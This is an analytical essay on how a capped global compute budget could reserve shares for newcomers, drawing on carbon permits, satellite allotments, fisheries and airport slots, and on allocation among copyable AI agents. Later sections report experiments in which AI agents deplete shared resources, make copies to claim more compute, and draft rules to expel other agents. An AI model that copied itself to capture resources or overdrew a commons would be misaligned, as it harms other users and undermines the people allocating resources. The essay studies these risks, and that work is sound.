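The EU emissions trading system limits greenhouse gas emissions from more than 12,000 power plants, factories, airlines and shipping companies. Each allowance lets its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Many factories get free allowances so that they don't move to countries with weaker climate policies. A factory that opened after the free allowances were handed out would miss them, so the EU keeps some in a New Entrants' Reserve.

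From 2005 to 2012, each country ran its own reserve. Italy's ran out in the second phase, and the government had to compensate latecomers with money. For the third phase, from 2013 to 2020, the EU set aside 5% of all allowances in one common reserve. It used 300 million allowances from this reserve to fund clean-energy projects, which left 480.2 million for newcomers.

This time the reserve was much too large. By January 2017, halfway through the phase, 527 installations had claims on 114.1 million allowances, less than a quarter of the reserve, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes status update for New Entrants' Reserve* (2017). Many of the recipients were existing factories, which could claim from the reserve when they expanded. In an earlier count reported by the news service Carbon Pulse, 259 expansions had received nearly 77 million allowances and 138 new facilities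 about 18 million.

The fourth phase began in 2021 with 331.3 million allowances in the reserve, including leftovers from the third. The reserve has since grown. When a factory's output falls by more than 15%, some of its free allowances go into the reserve. The European Commission (2025) reports that such changes, along with openings, closures and corrections, cut free allocation for 2021–2025 by a net 171.5 million. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) counted 486 million allowances in the reserve at the end of 2025. These would cover about 43% of the system's emissions that year and were worth €38 billion at the June 2026 price of roughly €79 each.

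People find other uses for a reserve that large. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would create an "Investment Booster" of 400 million allowances for companies that cut their emissions early. From 2028, it would hand them out first come, first served. Bloomberg's *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* (2026) cites unnamed people with knowledge of the plan who say the allowances would come from the newcomers' reserve and another buffer of free allowances. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree. If they do, much of the newcomers' reserve will probably go to existing companies.

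Leaving allowances unused had some benefit, because each allowance that nobody ever uses keeps a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air. The EU moves surplus allowances into its Market Stability Reserve and has permanently canceled nearly 3.5 billion of them since 2023, though the Commission now wants to end the cancellations. A compute authority could likewise retire whatever newcomers did not claim, if it thought the world would be safer with less compute, but it would have to commit to this in advance.

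Free allowances for new plants also weakened the incentive to build cleaner ones. Germany's rules for 2008–2012 gave a new coal-fired power plant allowances for up to 750 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and a new gas-fired one allowances for up to 365. At €20 an allowance, a coal plant expected to generate 7.5 million megawatt-hours a year got about €112 million worth of allowances annually, while a gas plant with the same expected output got about €55 million. The carbon price was meant to make coal more expensive than gas, but the coal plant's additional free allowances roughly canceled its extra carbon cost. German utilities ordered many coal plants in those years, although expensive gas and the planned closure of nuclear plants also encouraged them.

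The EU stopped giving free emissions allowances for electricity generation in 2013. Factories now get them based on the emissions of the most efficient 10% of plants making the same product, so an inefficient newcomer has to buy the rest of the allowances it needs. A compute reserve that gave each newcomer as many FLOP as it said it needed would repeat Germany's mistake, since wasteful developers would get more than efficient ones.

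Few companies seem to have entered just to collect allowances, presumably because they had to build a factory first. The Commission has still proposed tightening the rules. A plant that loses its permit and gets another in the same five-year period would have to wait until the next period to re-enter the system, so it couldn't close and reopen as a "new" plant. Companies that claim from the Investment Booster would have to post a bond guaranteeing that they finish their projects on time.

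The comparison with compute is weakest on demand. Emissions in the covered sectors have fallen by more than half since 2005, and a shrinking industry has few newcomers. World compute has been doubling every seven months, so a 5% reserve would be more likely to run out than to go unused. A new European factory that gets no allowances from the reserve can also buy them on the market, but a latecomer under a compute treaty without trading would not have that option.

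### Satellite positions for every country

A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, which makes it useful for television and communications. Two satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other, so governments register their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. For most frequencies the rule is first come, first served, so whoever files later has to avoid interfering with whoever filed earlier.

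Filing a claim costs much less than building a satellite, and many governments have claimed positions they had no means of using. Around 1990, Tonga claimed 16 geostationary positions. After other countries protested, it kept six and offered to rent them out for $2 million a year each. In 2021, Rwanda filed plans for about 327,000 satellites in low orbits, dozens of times the number then in orbit.

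ITU members have responded mainly with deadlines. A claim lapses if its owner has not brought it into use within seven years. Since 2019, operators of large constellations in the busiest frequency bands have also had to launch 10% of their satellites within two years after that deadline, half within five and all within seven. Seven years would be too long a deadline for compute, which would double 12 times in that period at its recent rate.

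For some frequencies, governments set shares aside instead. The ITU explains that as the orbit filled up, they created plans that reserve spectrum for every country, particularly those that cannot use it yet. The plan for communications satellites dates from 1988. According to ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2016), each allotment includes an orbital position, coverage of the country's own territory and 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, the same for India as for Malta.

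An allotment does not come with a satellite, though, and building and launching one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The allotment's details also reflect the technology and expectations of the time when governments set them. In 2019 members had to add a special procedure for countries that wanted to serve their own territory in ways their allotments did not allow, according to ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020).

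Unused shares can also lose value. In separate plans for broadcasting satellites, some countries' reserved frequencies had become of little use because of potential interference from newer networks. In 2019, ITU members agreed to let certain countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific apply for replacements. The ITU reports that 41 governments have applied successfully.

This damage results partly from the effort to avoid waste. Other operators may use the frequencies in the communications plan as long as they protect the national allotments, so the spectrum doesn't have to sit unused until every country has a satellite. But each additional network makes it harder to fit in the next one. An authority that lent out its compute reserve would have the same difficulty making room for newcomers if borrowers came to depend on it.

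The plan provides less well for countries that do not exist yet. It predates the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. It has a procedure for adding new members, but their allotments have to fit around networks already recorded. In October 2023, eight countries submitted *Inclusion in the Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B Plan) of new allotments* (ITU, 2023), which asked for allotments for new member states. One of the eight, Slovenia, had been independent for 32 years. The plan remains in force, and the next world conference that can amend it is due in 2027.

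Reserving 800 megahertz for each state at least keeps out claimants created just to get a share, because states are hard to create. Reserving shares for companies would not have this advantage.

The satellite plans also addressed an easier problem than a compute treaty would. They protect countries from interference without limiting the world's total number of satellites. A country that uses its orbital position 30 years late can still broadcast to its own people almost as well as one that started early, but if it used a compute quota that late, it would be competing with everything the others had built in the meantime.

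### Fish on the high seas

Tuna and many other fish cross national borders and swim in waters that belong to nobody. Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which has more than 90 parties, regional organizations set catch limits for these fish. Only states that join the relevant organization or follow its rules may fish. Any state with a "real interest" in the fishery can join, and existing members may not discriminate against it.

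Joining doesn't guarantee a worthwhile quota. Members have to consider the state of the stock, existing catches, the newcomer's contribution to conservation and the needs of communities that depend on fishing, but the agreement gives no formula for weighing them. There may also be nothing left to share. Van Dyke, in *Allocating fish across jurisdictions*, writes that most once-productive fisheries have been overfished. In 1999 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization warned prospective members that it had already allocated all its managed stocks, and that they could expect little beyond new fisheries and a small quota labeled "others".

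If members did promise newcomers generous shares, they might never agree to conserve the fish. This is the new-member problem, which the economists Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro analyzed in the 1990s. Suppose two countries are fishing a depleted stock and will earn $30 million each if they continue. If both stop for a few years, the stock will recover and be worth $50 million to each of them. But a healthy stock attracts other countries. If a third joins and all share equally, each gets about $33 million, still more than $30 million. If a fourth joins, each gets $25 million, so two countries that expect two newcomers do better to keep overfishing.

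The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization makes the same point about states that fish without joining the agreement. Citing Kaitala and Munro's 1997 paper, it says the agreement will be "still-born" if prospective members expect such free riding to leave them worse off than they would be without cooperating.

*The New Member Problem in the Cooperative Management of the Northern Atlantic*, a simulation of bluefin tuna fishing, found that new members posed no threat while the stock was very low, because fishing without an agreement paid so badly that existing members would cooperate anyway. The best joint plan began with a complete halt to fishing, but as the stock recovered, newcomers became more of a threat to the agreement.

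Making newcomers pay would solve the problem in the example. If the third and fourth countries each bought a quarter of the recovered fishery for $25 million, each founder would have $25 million worth of fish and $25 million in cash, as much as if nobody had joined. Poor countries would object that the founders were selling them fish from an ocean nobody owns. A waiting period before newcomers could fish would also let the founders recover some of what they gave up, without requiring newcomers to pay.

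Some newcomers have improved their position by fishing first and joining later. Australia, Japan and New Zealand founded the commission for southern bluefin tuna in 1994. South Korea and Taiwan built up catches outside it, then joined in 2001 and 2002 with quotas of 1,140 tonnes each. Admitting them was probably better for the fish than leaving them outside, but it rewarded the behavior that the commission was supposed to stop. A compute treaty that admitted outsiders on the basis of their holdings would also reward them for building up compute before those holdings were counted.

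The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, gave smaller fishing nations more quota without taking tonnage from the largest holder, the EU. The catch limit for bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean rose from about 23,200 tonnes in 2017 to 40,600 in 2023 as the stock recovered. The EU's share fell from 58% to 53%, but its quota grew from about 13,500 tonnes to 21,500. Everyone else's combined quota nearly doubled, from 9,700 tonnes to 19,100. A compute authority could do the same only if its cap kept rising.

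The new-member problem should be less severe for compute in one respect. Fish that a newcomer catches are gone, but if a compute cap makes a catastrophe less likely, existing members become safer when another country joins, because the newcomer is now under the cap too. Founders would lose only compute. Whether that loss outweighs the added safety depends on how dangerous they think an uncapped newcomer would be, and governments disagree about that far more than about the price of tuna.

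### Takeoff and landing slots

At a crowded airport, an airline needs a slot for every takeoff and every landing. Under EU rules adopted in 1993, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time can keep it for the same season the next year. New slots and those that airlines lose or give up go into a pool. The airport coordinator offers half of the pool to new entrants first, unless they ask for less (ACI EUROPE, *Practices and Recommendations related to New Entrants*, 2021).

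Half sounds generous, but hardly any slots reach the pool at the busiest airports. These figures, published by the European Commission (2011), cover various seasons from 2006 to 2010:

| Airport | Share of pool allocated under the new entrant rule | Share of all slots |
|---|---|---|
| London Heathrow | 48.4% | 0.4% |
| Paris Orly | 50.2% | 0.6% |
| Frankfurt | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Dublin | 9.1% | 1.5% |

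Heathrow is allowed up to 480,000 flights a year, so 0.4% is about five takeoffs or landings a day. Airlines kept around 99% of Heathrow's slots from one year to the next, which left the rule almost nothing to reserve there. At less crowded airports, where slots were easier to get, coordinators said few new entrants applied, so the rule went largely unused.

Some airlines did get slots under the rule. The Brazilian airline TAM used it in 2006 to start a daily flight between São Paulo and Heathrow in competition with British Airways, and again in 2010 for Rio de Janeiro. Air New Zealand used it to fly to Auckland via Hong Kong, which added a competitor on the London–Hong Kong route. But the pool rarely contained slots at convenient times. TAM had to leave Brazil around midnight, later than any of its other flights to Europe, to match the slots it could get in London.

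These are examples of more competition on particular routes, not of a serious rival to the dominant airline. British Airways and its sister airlines hold about half of Heathrow's slots. An airline normally counts as a new entrant only if it would have fewer than five slots at the airport that day, which allows at most two round trips. Beyond that, it must compete with everyone else for the rest of the pool. The rule tends to produce many small operators, none of which can offer the frequent flights and connections that business travelers want.

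During the pandemic, the EU temporarily raised the limit to fewer than seven slots. ACI EUROPE says the change responded to the risk that established airlines would use the relief measures to consolidate their positions. A wider definition of "new entrant" lets newcomers grow, but it also covers airlines that are hardly new. The Commission proposed a broader overhaul of the slot rules in 2011, but it stalled. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and its government has looked at more radical changes for a larger Heathrow. Oxera's *Slot allocation at an expanded Heathrow* describes a laboratory experiment that compared the existing rules with auctions, time-limited slots, and allocation without any rule for new entrants.

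Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million in 2016 for one daily pair of slots at Heathrow, so an airline that could get a pair free under the new entrant rule and then sell it would have made a large profit. The EU rules prevent quick sales by barring new entrants from transferring such slots until they have operated them for two equivalent seasons.

A worse side effect of the 80% rule, which is meant to prevent hoarding, is that an airline can satisfy it by flying planes nobody needs. Lufthansa said it would operate 18,000 unnecessary flights in the winter of 2021–22 to protect its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the threshold. Such flights are publicly visible and burn expensive fuel, whereas inspectors would struggle to spot pointless calculations in a data center.

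Airport slots resemble a flow budget of compute because an unused hour is lost, whether on a runway or a chip. But chips work equally well at midnight, so newcomers would not be left with the inconvenient hours. The size of their share would be a bigger obstacle, because a company with a tiny fraction of the leaders' compute cannot train a leading model, whereas an airline can run a profitable service with one flight a day.

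### What a compute reserve could copy

| Reserve | Could newcomers use their share? | What went to waste? | Claims made only for a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon permits | Yes, but expansions of old plants took most of an early count | Most of the reserve stayed unclaimed | Apparently few |
| Satellite plans | Only with money for a satellite, and some shares deteriorated | Some, though others may use the frequencies | None in the plans, many under first come, first served |
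| High-seas fisheries | Often very small | Little, because there was rarely a reserve | Some states fished first to strengthen their claims |
| Airport slots | Yes, for a few flights at awkward times | Little at Heathrow | Limited by the ban on quick sales, but established airlines flew empty planes |

None of these authorities forecast the number of newcomers well, and the EU's permit reserves were too small in one phase and too large in the next. That is a reason to prefer a self-correcting rule over a better reserve formula. The Heathrow pool could not correct itself, because it gained slots only when established airlines gave them up. An authority that auctions a fifth of all permits every year, or lets the cap grow and gives newcomers part of the growth, still has something to offer newcomers if its first forecast was wrong.

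It also matters whether each share of a reserve is large enough to use. If an authority kept 5% of a budget of 20 million H100-equivalents and 30 newcomers divided it equally, each would get about 33,000. OpenAI was using more than 50 times as much in December 2025. Newcomers could run a respectable business on that but, like TAM at Heathrow, they would not be a threat to anyone. Small shares are fine if the purpose is to give every country basic access, but if the purpose is competition at the frontier, the authority would do better to offer two or three large blocks and accept that most applicants will get nothing.

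Letting others use the reserve until newcomers arrive avoids most of the waste, as long as they have to give it back. The satellite plans allow long-lived networks to develop around unused allotments. One-year leases would be safer for compute, because chips are easy to redeploy and a company that knew its lease would end could use the leased chips to serve extra customers instead of building its whole business on them.

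The number of false claims depends mostly on how much a claim costs relative to what it is worth. Satellite filings cost little and multiplied, while applicants for carbon permits had to build a factory, and most of their claims were genuine. A compute authority could impose a similar cost by requiring a deposit, refundable only after a company has run its own data center for two years. Suppose a newcomer's share is worth $50 million and setting up a qualifying company costs $25 million. Without a deposit, a shell company that resells its share makes $25 million. If it also had to forfeit a $40 million deposit, it would lose $15 million. A genuine start-up would get its deposit back and lose only the interest, perhaps $8 million at 10% a year. The deposit would be hardest on newcomers that cannot borrow $40 million, so the authority might have to waive it for poor countries, which are easy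 to identify and cannot be created to claim a share.

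## AI agents that can be copied

An AI agent can be copied with a single command, so if an authority divided a compute budget equally among agents, whoever ran the most copies would get the most compute. This is harder to do with countries or companies, because nobody can found a country just to claim a share of compute, and setting up a company costs money.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyze this kind of contest. A Sybil is a false identity that somebody creates to get more than one share. Suppose *m* principals, meaning the people, companies or states behind the agents, divide a budget *B* according to how many agents each has. Each agent costs *c*. If a principal has *x* agents and the others have *y* between them, it gains

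*B* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*

It keeps adding copies until one more would cost as much as it brings in. If all the principals do this, each ends up with

*x* = *B*(*m* − 1)/(*m*²*c*)

If five principals share a budget of 100 units and making each copy uses the equivalent of 1 unit, each principal makes 16 copies. Each receives 20 units, the same as if everyone had registered one agent, but uses the equivalent of 16 units on copying. Together they use the equivalent of 80 of the 100 units.

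All five principals would do better with one agent each, because each would then keep 19 units. But if four of them registered one agent each, the fifth could register 16, receive 80 units and keep 64. If the other four had 16 agents each, a principal with one would receive about 1.5 units.

Reducing the resources needed per copy does not reduce the waste. If each copy takes 0.01 units, each principal makes 1,600 copies and the total used is still 80 units. If copying takes no resources, some principal can always gain by making more copies, so the contest has no equilibrium. The waste grows with the number of principals, since ten would use 90 units and a hundred would use 99.

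Allocating shares per agent would also reward principals for running many weak agents instead of a few capable ones. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run far more agents on a light model than on the most capable models.

### How fast the count can change

One company can multiply its agents quickly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort, begun on September 1, 2026, in which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to settle a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, and the group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. That group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

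A rival running 100 agents throughout would have had as many as the Euler group, but only 1% as many as the Navier–Stokes group a few days later. If the budget had been divided per agent, each side's share would therefore have depended on the day the agents were counted. Once the work was done, OpenAI could have shut its agents down as quickly as it had started them.

The compute that agents use is a steadier measure than their number. The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens, an average of 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. In the earlier example of equal shares, each person would get two million tokens a day. At that rate, the proof used one day's allowance for about 65,000 people, or for more people if OpenAI's model needs more compute per token than the example assumed.

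Some registered agents may not be separate agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals, or about 88 agents per person if they found everyone. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study that flagged 59.2–90.6% of the reviewers in three public agent registries as participants in coordinated Sybil campaigns. Those campaigns could only distort reputations, so a registry that handed out compute would presumably attract more of them.

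### Counting principals instead

The simplest remedy is to give shares to principals and let them divide those shares among their agents. Each of the five principals gets 20 units, and if one doubles its number of agents, each agent gets half as much. A company can choose between 10,000 weak agents and 100 strong ones without changing anyone else's share, and the authority doesn't have to decide what counts as one agent.

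It does have to tell principals apart, which is easy for states but harder for companies, because they can split into subsidiaries. For people, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests proof of personhood, a way of showing that an account belongs to a unique human. BrightID relies on people vouching for one another, while Worldcoin scans their irises.

Neither method works for the agents themselves because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, they have no bodies and cost almost nothing to duplicate. The paper suggests identifying agents by model fingerprints, statements from their operators or collateral. A fingerprint would stop OpenAI from claiming 10,000 shares for 10,000 copies of one model, but it might also group together millions of customers who use that model for different purposes. Relying on operators' statements would mean counting principals again.

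Proof of personhood also doesn't show who controls an agent. A company could pay a million people to register agents in their names and then use the agents itself. This is an obvious way around a ban on people selling their compute, but it does little harm if sales are allowed, since the company could have bought the compute openly.

Some agents may have no single principal. *Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that some will act for groups and others will operate independently in line with social goals. A flood-warning agent that serves a whole river basin could get its compute from a public quota, but somebody would have to decide which agents deserved a quota.

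### Equal budgets for bidding

Another position also allocates equal shares per person, but gives people money to bid with rather than compute itself. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that every user start with the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, urgent processing, datasets and tools.

Suppose five users have 100 credits each and 100 units of compute are for sale. If they all want the same thing, the price settles at 5 credits and each buys 20 units. A user with 50 agents has to split the same 100 credits among them, which leaves 2 credits per agent. When a sixth user arrives, the authority issues another 100 credits, the price rises to 6, and each user can buy 16.7 units. This is the same as equal division when everyone has the same needs. When needs differ, a user who is happy to wait can buy cheaper hours at night and get more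 than 16.7 units, while a user in a hurry can pay extra to go first.

The standard of fairness is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which an auction passes if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets make passing plausible, because any user could have bid for another user's bundle.

Users with equal credits can still fare unequally, because a better agent may bid more shrewdly or get more out of each unit. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. People who start with the best agents could therefore stay ahead even if the authority renewed everyone's credits each month. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one to bid for them. The authority could let them sell their credits, which would at least give them some income.

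### Rules that make false names pointless

If nobody can verify identities, the authority can try to choose a rule under which an agent gains nothing by registering twice. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof.

Many standard mechanisms fail this test. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction charges each winner the loss it causes to other bidders, so a bidder with one name does best by bidding its true value. Suppose company A would pay $10 million for two blocks of compute but has no use for just one, and company B values the pair at $8 million. A should win because it values the blocks more. But B can enter under two names and bid $9 million for one block under each. These bids total $18 million and beat A's. Each name pays $1 million, the difference between A's bid and the other name's bid, so B gets both blocks for $2 million.

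Makoto Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can be both false-name-proof and fully efficient, as Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note in their review of earlier work. For a single budget to be shared out, they derive the best false-name-proof rule that treats everyone alike and works at any copying cost. With *n* registered claimants, the authority hands out only

*B* × *n*/2ⁿ⁻¹

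and keeps the rest. Each new name therefore halves every share. With a budget of 100 and five claimants, each gets 6.25 units. If one of them registers a second time, each name gets 3.125, so its two names together still get 6.25. A third name would leave it with less.

The price of this protection is that most of the budget goes unused:

| Claimants | Handed out under the false-name-proof rule | Left after costs in a copying contest |
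|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 20 |
| 6 | 18.8 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 |

With seven or more claimants, the protection against copying wastes more than the copying would. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that other rules could hand out nearly everything if the claimants knew how many of them there were, but a compute authority could not count on them knowing this.

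A registration fee has a similar drawback. With five claimants and an equal split, a claimant who registers a second name gains about 13 units, so a fee of 14 units per name would deter this. But five honest claimants would then pay 70 units in fees. Refunding the fees per name would cancel their effect. The authority could spend them on something useful, which is still better than principals wasting the units on copies. Verifying identities looks cheaper than either method unless the checks are very expensive or easy to fool.

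### If AI systems have claims of their own

Counting only principals treats agents as tools, which would be unjust if some AI systems had interests that mattered in their own right. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, consider it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree. They also hold that two independent runs of the same conscious program produce twice as much experience as one. On that view, an authority could not ignore a second copy just because it duplicates the first.

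Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that fast copying would exhaust any equal stipend. Suppose a fixed fund pays each of 8.3 billion people $10,000 a year, and a million digital minds with an equal claim double in number every month. After 13 months, they roughly match the human population and the payment has halved. After 20 months, it is about $79 a year, which might support a digital mind but not a person. A cap on compute would eventually stop the growth, since every mind needs hardware, but the minds would then compete with everyone else for the limited compute.

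They suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to post a bond that covers its needs, or issuing a limited number of permits to reproduce. In a compute budget, the bond could be a permanent endowment. If a decent life took half a unit, a principal with 20 units could create at most 40 minds, and creating all 40 would leave nothing for its other work. Other claimants would lose nothing. Limiting permits would let the authority know the population in advance, but the authority would have to choose the limit. In politics, a mind that copied itself might similarly have to share its vote among the copies.

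Limits on copying AI agents would violate reproductive freedom if a government applied them to people. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit that too. This is a good argument for limiting copying, though it doesn't establish how strict the limits should be.

Limiting the number of digital minds may also not be enough. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates digital minds outweighing humans through their numbers with a single mind having a stronger claim than any human. A permit system addresses the first problem, but it would not help much if one mind could benefit from compute a thousand times as much as a person.

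Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest a compromise for a much richer future, in which such minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, would consider this almost as good as giving the minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would have grown so much.

That reasoning doesn't carry over to a tightly capped budget. If the cap were 20 million H100-equivalents, 0.01% would be 2,000, or one for every four million people. Bostrom and Shulman later suggested, as an example, that present humanity should control 10% of all accessible resources. Under the same cap, humans would have 2 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI and one small rival had at the end of 2025.

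### How servers divide computing time

AI companies already divide computing power among customers whose number changes by the minute. A simple queue serves requests in order of arrival, so one customer who sends thousands can delay everyone else. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the virtual token counter, which tracks how much service each customer has received and always serves the waiting customer with the lowest total next.

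A new client would otherwise start with a total of zero and could monopolize the server until it caught up. The method prevents this by raising the newcomer's total. If the waiting clients have totals of 50,000 and 52,000, the newcomer starts at 50,000. It gets a fair share from then on, but no compensation for the time before it arrived.

Tokens are a poor unit for dividing a compute budget because the computation each one requires depends on the request. *Equinox* (2025) shows that clients with equal token totals can get unequal service, and keeps separate counters for users' experience and the resources they consume. AI agents make fair division harder because delays accumulate over hundreds of requests, and one agent can create many others to help with its task.

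Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, deal with helpers by giving each job an equal claim and dividing it among the job's agents. With *G* processors, *N* active jobs and *k* active agents in a job, each agent is entitled to

min(1, *G*/(*N* × *k*))

of a processor. Suppose eight processors serve four jobs. A job with 20 agents is entitled to two processors, or a tenth of one for each agent. Creating another 20 agents would only halve that. A job with a single agent can use just one processor, so it gains from adding a second agent, but not a third.

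The Duru system continuously compares the service each job was entitled to with the work it has completed, and gives priority to the jobs furthest behind. It does this without predicting how long a job will take. In tests on three models and records of real agents' work, Duru cut the 99th-percentile delay relative to a fair share, which only the worst-treated 1% of jobs exceed, by an average of 44.4%. Its total output was between 91.8% and 127.4% of the leading alternative's.

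Systems built only for efficiency can be very unfair. Lee and colleagues tested one that keeps an agent's earlier text in memory while the agent waits for a tool, so the server doesn't have to process it again. On one set of tasks, this raised output to 3.5 times that of a simple queue. But with many agents running, the worst-treated 1% received at most about 4% of their fair share.

Schedulers come close to what a compute authority would need, because they redivide the whole capacity whenever a job arrives or ends, without keeping a reserve. But someone else has to identify the users. A customer who enters one task as ten jobs still gets ten shares under Duru's rule, and one who opens ten accounts gets ten counters under the older rule. Duru can also add processors when everyone is waiting too long, which a world at its compute cap could not do.

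### What agents do when nobody divides for them

If AI agents restrained themselves, an authority could leave more of the division to them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to test whether they do. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see one another's choices and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

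Most of the models emptied the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across three versions of the game. In another test, four agents settled into cooperation for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit. The resource then survived in only 5 of 15 runs, and the average harvest per agent fell by nearly half. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less. With so few runs, the fall in survival could be partly chance. The models tested are also far behind those of 2026.

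More recent models have also failed in similar tests. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed households that shared an energy reserve. Each agent had to keep its own power on and could not communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 1.2 times the fastest possible refill, their early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, so they were asking for everything they needed despite the shortage. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest.

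Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous one's. The agents behaved as though they cared much less about the future. Stronger reasoning may not help, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which it did not reliably lead to cooperation.

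In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents that provided images, text, video, code and voice shared a server with 20 teraFLOPS per round, or 4 each. Requests that made sense for each agent could together overload the server. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decided whether to use a resource without knowing its capacity or how many agents there were. Using a mix of models and letting agents learn from experience both made overload worse when the resource was scarce, but the same features brought overload close to zero when the resource was plentiful.

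Copies can also waste capacity by thinking alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence that a service had recovered but still left some of its capacity idle. Agents with identical information choose with identical probabilities, so without some way to coordinate, they cannot reliably split up to fit the available capacity. Suppose ten copies must choose between two servers with five places each. If each picks at random, an average of 1.2 places stay empty, compared with five if they all conclude that the same server is better.

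These are small, artificial tests, and in several of them the agents could not talk to each other. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, but they shared a principal and a goal. Agents that work for rivals have less reason to cooperate, so an authority would be unwise to rely on their restraint without enforced quotas.

Agents might instead write the quotas themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extended GovSim so that five agents could propose rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules could fine agents for overfishing, move resources between them or expel a member. In one version, the lake could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them. The researchers could also steer the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves or others.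 A principal could presumably steer its own agents to vote for expelling everyone else's, and if each agent had a vote, the principal could make enough copies to win.

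## Whether the largest holders would accept a split

No authority can impose a compute quota on the United States or China, which together have about 82% of the AI compute acquired since 2022. Both would have to agree to a division, and each would compare its share with what it expects to have without a deal.

### What each side would accept

Suppose the two countries divide a fixed total between them. Let *e* be the share a country expects to hold without a deal, and *r* the chance, in its view, that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If a deal removes that risk and the value of compute is proportional to the amount, the country should accept any share of at least

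*s* = *e* × (1 − *r*)

A deal is possible only if the two minimums add up to 100% or less. If the countries agree about the future, their expected shares add up to exactly 100%, and any risk at all leaves room for a deal. But rivals tend to be optimistic. Say the United States expects 90% and China expects 30%. If both put the risk at 10%, their minimums are 81% and 27%, which add up to 108%. At 20%, the minimums fall to 72% and 24%, leaving four percentage points to bargain over. With these expectations, both have to put the risk above about 17%.

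Neither of the simplest rules produces a split in that range. Freezing present holdings would give the United States about 88% of the two countries' combined compute and China 12%, half its minimum. Dividing by population would give the United States about 20%. Blending the two rules, with a 20% weight on population, would give the United States 74%, which both countries could accept, but there is no principled reason to choose a weight of 20% over 5% or 50%.

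Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China cap compute and sell permits, would also cap robots. The United States leads in compute, but China has roughly five times as many industrial robots and four times as many people. A per-person limit would therefore reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on current robot numbers. One possible bargain is to freeze both compute and robots, so that each country keeps its lead. Negotiators could also leave robots for a later agreement, which would simplify the first one but give them less to trade.

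The formula also assumes that a quarter of the compute is worth a quarter as much as the whole. Lawfare describes a fear that makes this doubtful, which is that coming second in AI could mean annihilation in a war with an opponent whose military dominance was unassailable. A government that believes this will want security guarantees and may not accept any share smaller than its rival's.

### Why a growing power resists a fixed share

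China's expected 30% could be the average of a share that rises steadily from 12% to 48% over ten years. A fixed 24% would then be just acceptable at signing. Five years later, China would expect to average 39% over the rest of the period without a deal. Its minimum would then be about 31%, so it would have reason to leave.

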